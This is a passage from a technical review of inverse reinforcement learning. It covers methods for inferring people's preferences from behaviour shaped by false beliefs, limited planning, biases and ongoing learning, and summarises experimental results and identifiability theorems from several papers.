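Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, explain people's errors by assuming that they act almost optimally given the dynamics they believe in, and try to infer those beliefs. For example, a tennis player who hits the ball into the net may have made a shot that would have been good if the physics were slightly different.

Their method has two stages. First, the observer watches her do tasks whose reward functions it already knows. It scores each action by the reward she expects plus the value of the state she expects to reach:

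Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

Here T is the dynamics as she imagines them, V is the value of a state, and γ is a discount factor. She chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with Q as the value of each action. Ordinary IRL solves for R given T, whereas this stage solves for T given R. In the second stage, the observer uses this inferred T to infer what she wants in new tasks.

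To infer what a player believes each button does, the observer needs to watch her pursue several different known targets. If she always heads for the same one, the observer can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads there. It also helps to assume that her beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

In simulation, the method recovered the beliefs of a player who thought inertia didn't exist. It also inferred accurate rewards from a player whose controls were scrambled, where standard IRL failed. A rival method for learning the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did much worse, which Reddy and colleagues connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The known tasks supply the normative assumption, because the observer already knows what counts as success in them.

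They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions best suited a game slower than the real one. An assistant worked out where each keypress would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

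This doesn't show that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the physics but had slow fingers would also play as if the game were slower. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might help any player, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The distinction would matter to an adviser deciding whether to tell someone a fact or do a calculation for them, though it hardly matters for landing a spacecraft. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it doesn't account for players who are still learning.

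### Limited planning

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on how good it is, but not on how hard that is to discover. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate the problem with a maze in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Someone chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but chooses the blue one when the best route to the orange one takes more search to find, even though that route is no longer than before. A limit on how far ahead the person looks explains both choices, which no fixed values for the two stars can do.

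*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds such a limit into the planner. Its simulated player examines a limited number of future states, acts on the resulting partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out. The observer keeps many guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move, and it extends a plan only when it needs to.

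This lets the observer learn from people's failures. In one game, a player collects coloured gems from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player uses a key on the first door towards the blue gem without noticing that the route needs two keys from elsewhere, and gets stuck. Methods that assume every goal is achievable can't explain this behaviour, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer infers that the player wanted the blue gem.

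In a pilot study, eight people watched ten games and guessed the player's goal during each one. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planning observer's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. When a player turned back to fetch a second key, the Boltzmann observer's guesses still favoured the old goal, because random noise makes it fairly likely that someone will undo a step. Five people also played the game themselves, which gave a small but better test than agreement with onlookers. Three-quarters of the way through, the limited-planning observer's guess among three gems was right 79 percent of the time.

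Inferring which of three gems someone wants is much simpler than inferring what they want in life. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a 2024 successor, replaces the fixed list of goals with goals the observer proposes from what it sees. For example, when a player in a word-building game puts the letter i on top of n, the observer considers "pink".

Jacob and colleagues make the amount of planning another unknown. Their observer averages over possible budgets b:

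P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, R, b), summed over all budgets b

Running the planner separately for every budget would be slow. But many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so one run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

In simulated mazes, this observer predicted 44 percent of moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann observer, but the simulated walkers followed its planning model exactly. With real people, the advantage almost disappeared. Jacob and colleagues tested the observer on a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out. When they grouped players by skill, it identified the intended colour 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a competing model. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the competing model. In chess, it predicted 44.2 percent of moves,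 compared with 43.8 percent for a model that adjusted a different part of the search.

The inferred budgets are more persuasive than the predictions. They were larger for stronger chess players and for games with longer time limits, as they should be if they measure planning. But the chess results don't show whether knowing the budget improves the inference of preferences, because the observer already assumed that everyone wanted to win.

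### Choices that depend on the alternatives

People's choices between two options can change when a third appears. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70 percent of people choose a trip to Paris and 30 percent a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a trip to London without the coffee is also offered, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 percent.

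The Boltzmann model can't produce this. It keeps the odds between the first two trips at seven to three whatever else is on offer, so adding another trip can only lower London's share. Some researchers have taken such reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences.

De Peuter and colleagues use a cognitive model, developed by Andrew Howes and others, in which preferences stay the same. The traveller has only a rough estimate of how much she would enjoy each trip, along with rough comparisons of the trips' features. Paris and London are hard to compare, but London with coffee is clearly better than London without. Winning a comparison is some evidence that an option is good, so she sensibly raises her estimate of London with coffee.

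The exact calculation is too slow for practical inference, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They tested the approximation on human choices about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. By a standard measure, its prediction error was about 6 percent lower than the Boltzmann formula's for hotels and 1 to 3 percent lower for the rest. A purely statistical model from *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), which learns from the data how the available options change people's priorities, did better on districts and cars. Combining the two models gave the lowest error on districts and properties and tied for the lowest on hotels, so the psychological theory helps but misses some patterns in people's choices.

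More recent work has made the statistical models more flexible. *DeepHalo* (2026) presents a neural network that can approximate any pattern in how choices depend on the alternatives, when given only the identities of the options. This helps with prediction, but it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem for inferring preferences. When a model can fit any pattern, a good fit doesn't show which part is preference and which is the influence of the other options.

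### Errors as the best use of limited thought

The limited planner and the uncertain traveller both reflect what cognitive scientists call resource rationality or computational rationality, the idea that people make the best use of their limited capacity to think. In the simplest version, a person chooses a way of deciding that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for the thinking it requires.

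For example, route A might be four minutes faster than B on four mornings out of five, and four minutes slower on the fifth. If checking the departures is as much trouble to the commuter as an extra minute of travel, it isn't worthwhile, because it would save her only 0.8 minutes on average. She therefore takes A every day, even though it is the slower route one day in five. An observer that ignores the effort of checking might conclude that she dislikes B. If someone puts a departures screen in her kitchen, so that checking takes no effort, she should start taking B on the mornings when it is faster. A Boltzmann observer with a fixed β would expect no change, since the screen doesn't alter the value of either route.

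This gives the observer a reason to reject the anti-greedy commuter, who thinks as much as the greedy one but gets the worst result. It also explains why people make the errors they do, so the observer doesn't have to add each error from a list of biases.

An observer can explain almost any behaviour as rational by assuming that the person faces some burden. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, who would refuse a treatment that works, could be making the best use of his resources if thinking about his health is painful enough. Without independent evidence of these burdens, such as the chess time limits, no behaviour could count against the theory.

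Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a general version. Their planner maximises expected reward minus separate penalties for complicated decisions, for a complicated picture of the world and for revising beliefs. The analyst fixes some of these quantities in advance and infers the others from behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the impossibility result means the analyst must fix something, but point out that this needn't be perfect rationality. For instance, a hospital could specify what doctors should aim for and then infer how flexible or optimistic each doctor is.

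### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who knows what kind of mistakes a person makes can often infer that person's preferences more easily than those of a perfectly rational person.

If the commuter chose perfectly, she would take A every morning whether it was one minute better or twenty. But she sometimes slips, more often when the gap is small, so an observer that knows β can infer the size of the gap from her taking A 73 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann behaviour reveals it completely.

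They simulated Boltzmann noise and seven other kinds of irrationality, each by changing one part of the standard equation for optimal planning. One simulated person overestimated the chance of good outcomes, another felt losses more than gains, and others looked only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random environments, the observer had to work out which of 64 reward functions a person had. Every kind of irrationality except the distorted view of gains and losses made the inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths. The inference was most accurate when the person was overoptimistic to a particular degree.

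In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into a gap between two cars whichever of four reward functions she had, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one it was. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. On average, watching the three-step driver was about as informative as narrowing the four reward functions to two.

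These gains depend on a correct model of the person. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had a systematic bias, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann noise, as was mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

These experiments used only simulated people, each with a single bias. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't use real people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. If experimenters misunderstood someone's biases, they would also misread her stated preferences and would never find out.

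### Learning the planner from data

Writing biases into the planner by hand requires someone to choose the right ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer that knows about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer that attributes the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and try to help by deleting the draft so that they can write it again.

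Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They could train the network to match a person's behaviour if the rewards were known, or adjust the rewards until the output matched the behaviour if the network was already trained. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this can't work without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions.

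Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the planner on those, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in the others. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, but assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and infers a first set of rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Both algorithms also assume the person plans the same way in every task.

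The tests used 12 kinds of simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. Six had no random noise: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were the same with Boltzmann noise added. The scores below show how much reward an ideal planner would get by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Planner the observer used | Average over all 12 | Optimal person | Same person with noise |
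|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Neural, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Neural, Algorithm 1 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Neural, Algorithm 2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Neural, Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact, nearly optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Among the neural planners, learning people's biases worked better on average than assuming them. Shah and colleagues judged this gain small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural approximation, but their results are more mixed than that suggests. Without noise, the exact planner beat both algorithms for all six people, even the biased ones. With noise, Algorithm 1 beat the exact planner for five of the six, often by a wide margin. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well in both cases.

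Without its optimal start, Algorithm 2 inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour better than the full algorithm did. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's actions, against 64 percent for the full algorithm. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using known ones. Their complaint about neural planners may now be out of date. Their other worry, the assumption that people plan the same way in every task, doesn't depend on the technology. They call this assumption "very strong", because people probably have separate rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

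The assumption matters because the observer uses what it learned in one setting to decide how much of a person's behaviour in another reflects preference and how much reflects error. It might know that a traveller wants to catch her flights, see her repeatedly reach the airport 20 minutes late, and infer that she underestimates journeys by 20 minutes. If she then arrives 20 minutes late for dinner parties, it will conclude that she meant to be on time. But she may judge those journeys perfectly and prefer to arrive when the other guests have settled in. An assistant that got her there on time would make her evening worse, and more data about airports wouldn't correct the mistake. The method of Reddy and colleagues has the same weakness, because it applies beliefs inferred from known tasks to unknown ones.

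### Ambiguity under a correct model

Even an observer with exactly the right model of how a person plans may be unable to infer the person's reward function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves this for hyperbolic discounters and anyone else whose preferences reverse as time passes. Only exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each step of delay, never causes such reversals.

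Their example is a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, while going home is worth 0. With k at 1, a person at the entrance values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A third type, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, joins and exercises as planned.

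A rival explanation fits the naive person's behaviour equally well. In it, buying the membership is worth 1 to her, exercising is worth −1 and the later benefit is worth nothing. At the entrance, joining is again worth 1, because she plans to join and go straight home. Once she has joined, exercising is again worth −1. Both decisions have the same gap in value as before, so even her random errors in the Boltzmann model will be equally frequent. But the naive woman wants to be fit and keeps failing, while the woman in the rival explanation likes having a membership and hates exercise. If neither discounted the future, the naive woman would exercise and the other would still go home.

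Skalse and Abate show that this is the usual situation. Their theorem covers environments that end after a limited number of steps and in which the person has some influence over where she ends up. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The only exception is when the exponential discounter weighs the next step exactly as the person does. An assistant meant to serve the person's considered preferences, free of her impatience, couldn't work them out from her behaviour in that environment, even with unlimited data.

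This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that biases can make people's preferences easier to infer. Their observer chose from a short list of reward functions, such as the 64 in the random environments, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A bias can help to distinguish between the reward functions on a list, but it can't rule out those missing from it. In the gym example, most people would dismiss the second explanation because few people enjoy owning a membership for its own sake. They would be relying on knowledge of what people tend to want, which isn't part of a model of how people discount the future.

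## The view that a learner's changing behaviour reveals preferences

The planners in the previous section stay the same over time, but real people get better at things. An observer that collects data only after they have finished learning might miss useful evidence. For example, someone who orders a dish once and never again reveals more about how much they dislike it than someone who never tries it. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) take up Russell's 1998 question of whether an observer can work out the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

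### Reactions to outcomes

Giles and Chan start with a choice between two actions, A and B. A usually produces an apple and B a banana, but each sometimes produces the other fruit, with a probability they call noise. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

Suppose her favourite fruit is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. If she already knows how the actions work and there is no noise, she picks A 88 percent of the time when she prefers apples. An observer that starts out thinking either preference equally likely is 98 percent sure she prefers apples after seeing her pick A twice. But at a noise level of 0.5, each action produces an apple half the time. Both actions are then worth the same to her, so she picks each equally often whichever fruit she prefers, and the observer learns nothing about her preference however long it watches.

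Now suppose she is a beginner who values both actions at zero. Her first choice is random, so it reveals nothing about her preferences. Say she picks A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now thinks A is worth 1 and picks it again with 73 percent probability. If she prefers bananas, she thinks A is worth −1 and picks it again with 27 percent probability. Seeing her repeat A therefore raises the observer's confidence that she likes apples from 50 to 73 percent. Repeating A would raise that confidence at any noise level, because the observer can see which fruit she got and only has to interpret her reaction to it.

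At a noise level of 0.5, her reaction is a mistake, since A had nothing to do with the apple. The observer can learn from the mistake because it knows how she makes it. The observer also has to see the fruit. If it saw only her choices at this noise level, she would seem to repeat or switch at random.

### Replaying the lessons

For longer records, Giles and Chan's observer runs a simulated learner for each candidate reward function. After each attempt at a task, it calculates how likely each simulated learner was to behave as the person did, and updates the candidates' probabilities. It then gives each simulated learner the rewards that its own candidate assigns to what happened, so the simulated learners learn different things from the same events.

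A learner's changing behaviour can resolve an ambiguity that more data from a settled person can't. In one test, Giles and Chan used four reward functions related by potential shaping, which adds bonuses that later losses cancel out. A settled Boltzmann chooser behaves identically under all four. A beginner doesn't yet know that the losses are coming, so the early bonuses affect what she does. After 500 attempts by a learner with β at 5, the observer was almost certain of the right reward function. However, it had been given the learner's starting values, which were all zero. Real people start with their own expectations, and an observer that had to guess them would have less information.

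The main experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two goal squares. Each goal was worth between 0 and 4, giving 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 percent. The walker sometimes slipped sideways instead of going where she intended. A walker who was still learning could reveal more about her preferences than a settled walker when choices were fairly random (β = 2), but she revealed less when choices were more reliable (β = 10).

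Giles and Chan then gave the observer the wrong model. When it treated a learner as settled, or a settled walker as a learner, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the original 4 percent after 181 attempts. An observer that ignored learning did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

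An observer with a roughly correct model of learning did much better. Giles and Chan used a number between 0 and 1, λ (lambda), to vary how far ahead the learner looked when judging an action. At 0, she judges an action by its immediate reward plus what she already expects from the next square. At 1, she waits to see how the whole attempt turns out. When her λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent after 181 attempts. That is five times the prior, but still low. Assuming the most mistaken values of λ worked about as badly as ignoring learning.

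In further tests on small random environments, each attempt by a learner revealed less about their preferences than an attempt by a settled person, but 200 attempts by a learner revealed more than 200 by a settled person. This is because the learner's attempts gave evidence about many different aspects of their preferences, while the settled person's attempts kept repeating the same evidence. The learners were all simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn in the same way.

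### Inferring rewards from improvement

Earlier methods make more specific assumptions about how people improve. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't understand their conversation, but he sees her strategy improve. Jacq and colleagues ask whether Bob could work out what Alice is aiming for and play better than she does.

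Their observer assumes that each policy is an improvement on the last. The learner works out how valuable each action would be if she otherwise carried on as before, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The logarithm of her new policy therefore reveals those values, apart from a constant in each state. To get from values to rewards, the observer has to remove the part that comes from later steps. For two successive policies π₁ and π₂, the result is:

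r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ × (average KL divergence between π₁ and π₂ in the next state)

Here α is 1/β, γ is the discount factor, and KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula gives the true reward function up to potential shaping.

In a small grid where the observer knew both policies exactly, the learner's second policy scored 0.72, while an agent trained on the inferred rewards scored 5.68, the maximum. When the observer saw only samples of behaviour, it still beat three of four kinds of learner, including one that improved in random steps. In simulated robot tasks, it beat the learner in three of four. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls over early in training, where the inferred rewards produced worse behaviour than the learner's initial behaviour. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook falling over for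 something the learner wanted.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that human learning includes setbacks, so later behaviour isn't always better. They assume only that each change is a step in the direction that would increase expected reward fastest, even if the step turns out badly. They also assume that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and crowding. Then:

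change in policy = step size × effect of the policy on each feature × weight of each feature

The observer estimates the change and the effects from behaviour, then solves for the weights. If the estimates are accurate, a single step can be enough. This method found a good reward function for Hopper, where the method of Jacq and colleagues had failed. But the equation doesn't help once the learner stops changing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows any reward function, not just a weighted sum, but assumes that the step size is small and that the observer knows it.

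### Inferring preferences from persistence

Guo and colleagues infer preferences from how long a person persists with an option before giving it up. Their observer sees only the choices, not the outcomes, so it has less information than the observer in the apple example.

One of their learners tries every remaining option in turn. She drops an option when its average reward falls too far behind the best one, and the margin she allows shrinks as she gains experience. If she has T rounds in all and has tried each option n times, the margin is:

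2 × √(2 ln T / n)

When the learner drops an option, the gap in value must be close to the margin at that moment. Suppose a commuter follows this rule over 1,000 mornings, with rewards between 0 and 1. If she gives up on route B after 100 tries, the observer infers that B is about 0.74 worse than A. If she gives up after 400 tries, the observer infers a gap of about 0.37.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is nearly as good as if the observer had seen every reward. No method can do much better, whatever rule the learner follows. As a result, the observer learns less about how bad an option is when a person abandons it quickly.

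The observer also has to know the rule. If it knows the form of the margin but not its size, it can still infer that one option is twice as far behind as another. Other rules reveal much less. For example, the commuter could choose at random for 100 mornings and then take whichever route had gone best for the other 900. This can be a good way to learn, but her random choices reveal nothing, and her later choices reveal only which route she thinks is best.

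### Helping someone who is still learning

An assistant has to act on what it infers, which can affect what the person learns next. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who repeatedly suggests one of several options with unknown rewards. A robot sees each suggestion and decides which option the person actually takes. The person then sees the reward, but the robot doesn't.

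If the person already knows what she likes and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can choose whichever option she has suggested most often. This can fail permanently with a learner who suggests whatever has worked best so far. If early bad luck puts her off the better option, she stops suggesting it and the robot stops choosing it, so neither finds out that it was better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by making her try every option occasionally, but less and less often. The average loss then shrinks to zero, provided she suggests the option with the best record more often than any other.

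A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. For example, someone who repeats an option after a reward and switches otherwise never settles on the best option on her own. But a robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last choice was rewarded, so it can learn for her which option is best. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair lost 3.5 rewards on average, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

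The robot needs the right model of the learner, though. A simulated learner who usually picked the option with the best record gained 2.13 rewards from a robot that modelled her correctly, but lost 3.95 when the robot assumed she already knew the best option. Robots trained for four other kinds of learner also made her worse off. Giles and Chan found that a roughly correct learning model is usually enough, but their observer was wrong only about one setting of the learning rule, while these robots had the wrong rule.

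### Guarantees for broad classes of learner

Russell returned to his 1998 question in May 2026, in a paper with Abdel Sadek and other colleagues. They ask what an observer can infer without knowing exactly how the person learns. The observer sees each action but none of the rewards, and makes a new estimate of the reward function after every step. They consider two models of the learner.

A no-regret learner can learn in any way, as long as her average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If R is the true reward function and aₜ is her action at step t, then after T steps:

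T × R(best action) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)] ≤ f(T)

Here f(T) must grow more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) is √T, she can lose at most 10 in her first 100 steps (0.1 per step) and at most 100 in her first 10,000 steps (0.01 per step).

The other learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards in place of the true ones. Her estimates improve, and the largest error at each step, summed over all the steps, is at most f(T). Because β stays fixed, she keeps making mistakes forever, but eventually her mistakes reflect the true rewards.

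Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three main ways. The weakest measure, best-response distance, is the reward lost by taking whichever action the observer thinks is best. A stricter one is the KL divergence between the choice probabilities that the estimated and true rewards would produce. The strictest is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action. For each measure, a guarantee means that the total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average error per step approaches zero.

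| Learner | Best action | Boltzmann choice probabilities | Whole reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Guaranteed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Converging to Boltzmann | Conjectured | Conjectured | Guaranteed |

The pattern is the same for a single repeated choice and for environments with several states.

#### The no-regret learner

To track the best action, the observer estimates a reward of 1 for whatever the person did last and 0 for everything else. If it acts on this estimate, it copies her one step late. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 on its first guess, and at each later step it loses what she lost the step before. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is the bound on her total loss.

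With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound equal to the number of states plus f(T), which allows for one blind guess per state. This bound also seems to require that a wrong guess loses at most 1. If the first choice is between two doors that lock once entered, and the learner happens to pick the right one, an observer that guesses wrong does worse at every later step.

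The observer can't recover the rest of the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using a learner who always picks the same action. For example, a commuter might take route A every morning. Her behaviour is the same, and she has no regret, whether the routes are worth 0.5 each or A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The observer's safest guess is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is wrong by 0.25 in either case. Any other guess has a larger error in at least one case. Over 1,000 mornings, the total error is therefore at least 250 in one of the cases, and it grows in proportion to time.

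The estimate that closely tracks the best action is the greedy explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's list of degenerate explanations, in which a person wants to do exactly what she does. If we assume that she learns, the estimate is a reliable guide to her best action, but it doesn't show why she prefers that action or by how much.

#### The learner who converges to Boltzmann choice

For this learner, the observer counts how often she has taken each action so far and inverts the Boltzmann formula. If p(a) is the share of her choices that went to action a, its estimated reward is:

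R(a) = [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions] / β + constant

The constant only sets the zero point. For a commuter who has taken A on 73 percent of mornings, with β at 1, the formula gives about 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives the same gap of 1 because the calculation is the same. The new result is a proof that this calculation still works when the person was still learning during part of the record.

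Suppose she splits her first 20 mornings evenly and then settles at 73 percent. If her later choices match that percentage exactly, the inferred gap is 0.77 after 100 mornings and 0.97 after 1,000, compared with a true value of 0.99. The early mornings pull the estimate below the true value, though by less as later choices accumulate, whereas in the apple example the change in behaviour was the evidence.

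The general bound has two parts. If there are m actions and the observer accepts a probability δ of failure, then at each step t its largest error is at most:

(1/κ) × [(2/β) × √(2 ln(2m(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)]

The square-root term comes from the observer's limited sample of her choices, and the last term comes from her mistakes about the rewards. When f(t) is √t, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

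The bound's weak point is κ (kappa), the probability of her rarest action in the record so far or in the policy she is heading towards, whichever is smaller. If β is 2 and one route is 5 units worse than the best, she would take it about once in 22,000 mornings, which is more than a working lifetime. The bound also applies only once she has tried every action at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this may ignore a long initial period when there are many actions.

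They conjecture that an observer can match her choice probabilities with a total error of order β√(mT) for a single repeated choice, and that a similar bound holds for several states. They prove that an observer that met these bounds would also find her best action. The gap in the table is narrower than it looks, at least for a single choice, because the existing guarantee already covers the best action once she has tried every action. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the real best one. The conjectured bounds would remove the penalty for rare actions.

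### Why the best action is too little

An observer that knows only the best action can advise the commuter as long as nothing changes. Suppose route A is worth 1 to her, and either B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0, or the reverse. She takes A every morning in both cases, so when engineering works close A, the observer cannot tell whether to recommend B or C.

Her mistakes would have distinguished the two cases, because with β at 1, a Boltzmann chooser whose behaviour has settled takes B on 40 percent of mornings in the first case and 16 percent in the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that identifying the best action may have little practical use, and would prefer a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

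Their positive result doesn't fully provide this when there are several states. The observer then infers each action's value including the rewards that follow later, and that value can change when the dynamics do. If the observer knows the dynamics, it can try to subtract the later rewards. But behaviour only shows how the actions within a state compare, and the proof treats the sum of their values in each state as given. Without that sum, the observer can find the reward function only up to potential shaping. As Jacq and colleagues note, shaping that makes no difference under the old dynamics may matter under new ones. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards inferred in one environment transfer to new dynamics only if what behaviour can reveal in the two cases overlaps enough.

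### When learning stops too early

These guarantees depend on the person eventually choosing well. Suppose route B is better by an average of 0.2 per morning, but a newcomer tries it three times, meets a signal failure each time and never takes it again. Over 1,000 mornings she loses about 200, and her average loss never shrinks. The observer that copies her last action recommends A every day and also loses about 200. Its bound of 1 + f(T) still holds, but f(T) now grows as fast as T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the observer's average loss will shrink.

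The method based on frequencies does worse. With β at 1, it estimates that A is better than B by 5.8 units after 1,000 mornings and by 8.1 units after 10,000, so more data strengthens the inference of a preference that she doesn't have. A Boltzmann learner would keep trying B occasionally and discover her mistake, but many people don't behave like that. Some of the London commuters in the Tube strike study apparently found a better route only because the strike forced them to look.

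The other methods fail in different ways. If a person's choices get steadily worse, the method of Jacq and colleagues will treat whatever she is drifting towards as rewarding. The method of Ramponi and colleagues relies on small improvements in behaviour, so it can infer nothing from someone who has settled on behaviour that no small change would improve, even if a large one would.

Giles and Chan's approach works best for the newcomer, provided the observer knows about the signal failures. When it replays her three bad mornings, the simulated commuter who would prefer a normal day on B also gives up B. Further mornings on A then reveal little about her preference, and the observer rightly remains unsure. Giles and Chan note that their simulated learners may not converge if they explore too little. Their method doesn't require convergence, but it needs a record of what the person experienced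 and a good model of how she learns from it.

Some mistakes also persist no matter how much experience a person has. The behaviour of someone who keeps forgetting her passwords, or of a smoker in denial about the risks, may have stopped changing long ago. Methods that assume convergence treat this stable behaviour as what the person wants.

#### A test with real people

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) proposed using the no-regret assumption to infer how much advertisers value a click from their bids in online auctions. For each possible value, the observer calculates how much the advertiser lost by not making the best fixed bid throughout, then picks the value with the smallest loss. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the auction's rules determine what every bid would have earned at any given value, so the observer has only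 one number to find. Researchers have since tested the assumption on people whose rewards they knew.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the method with 120 people. Groups of five bid against each other in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. The experimenters had assigned each player a value between 21 and 45 coins per click, so they could compare the inferred values with the real ones.

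Players learned during the session, and their regret fell. But in the second half, when regret had levelled off, players with the lowest value were still losing more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value lost less than 6 percent. In auctions where the best strategy is to bid one's true value, the values inferred by the no-regret method were wrong by about 40 percent for the lowest group and 13 percent for the highest. Its overall error was 23.4 percent, the same as from averaging each player's bids. In a more complicated type of auction, the no-regret method had an error of 25.5 percent, compared with 28.9 and 30.6 percent for two standard methods.

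The low-value players kept bidding too much, so the method usually overestimated what a click was worth to them. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so the overbidding can't be explained by these players being less capable. Nisan and Noti suggest that losing was frustrating and that the players kept trying to win. If so, whether the method was wrong depends partly on what counts as a preference. Overbidding was an expensive mistake if only coins count, but some players may have been giving up coins for the pleasure of winning.

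## The view that several environments settle the question

A learner's changing behaviour can reveal preferences that settled behaviour hides, and so can moving someone who has finished learning into a different environment. Researchers who favour the second approach accept that many reward functions fit a person's behaviour in one environment, but argue that few of them will also fit the person's behaviour in another.

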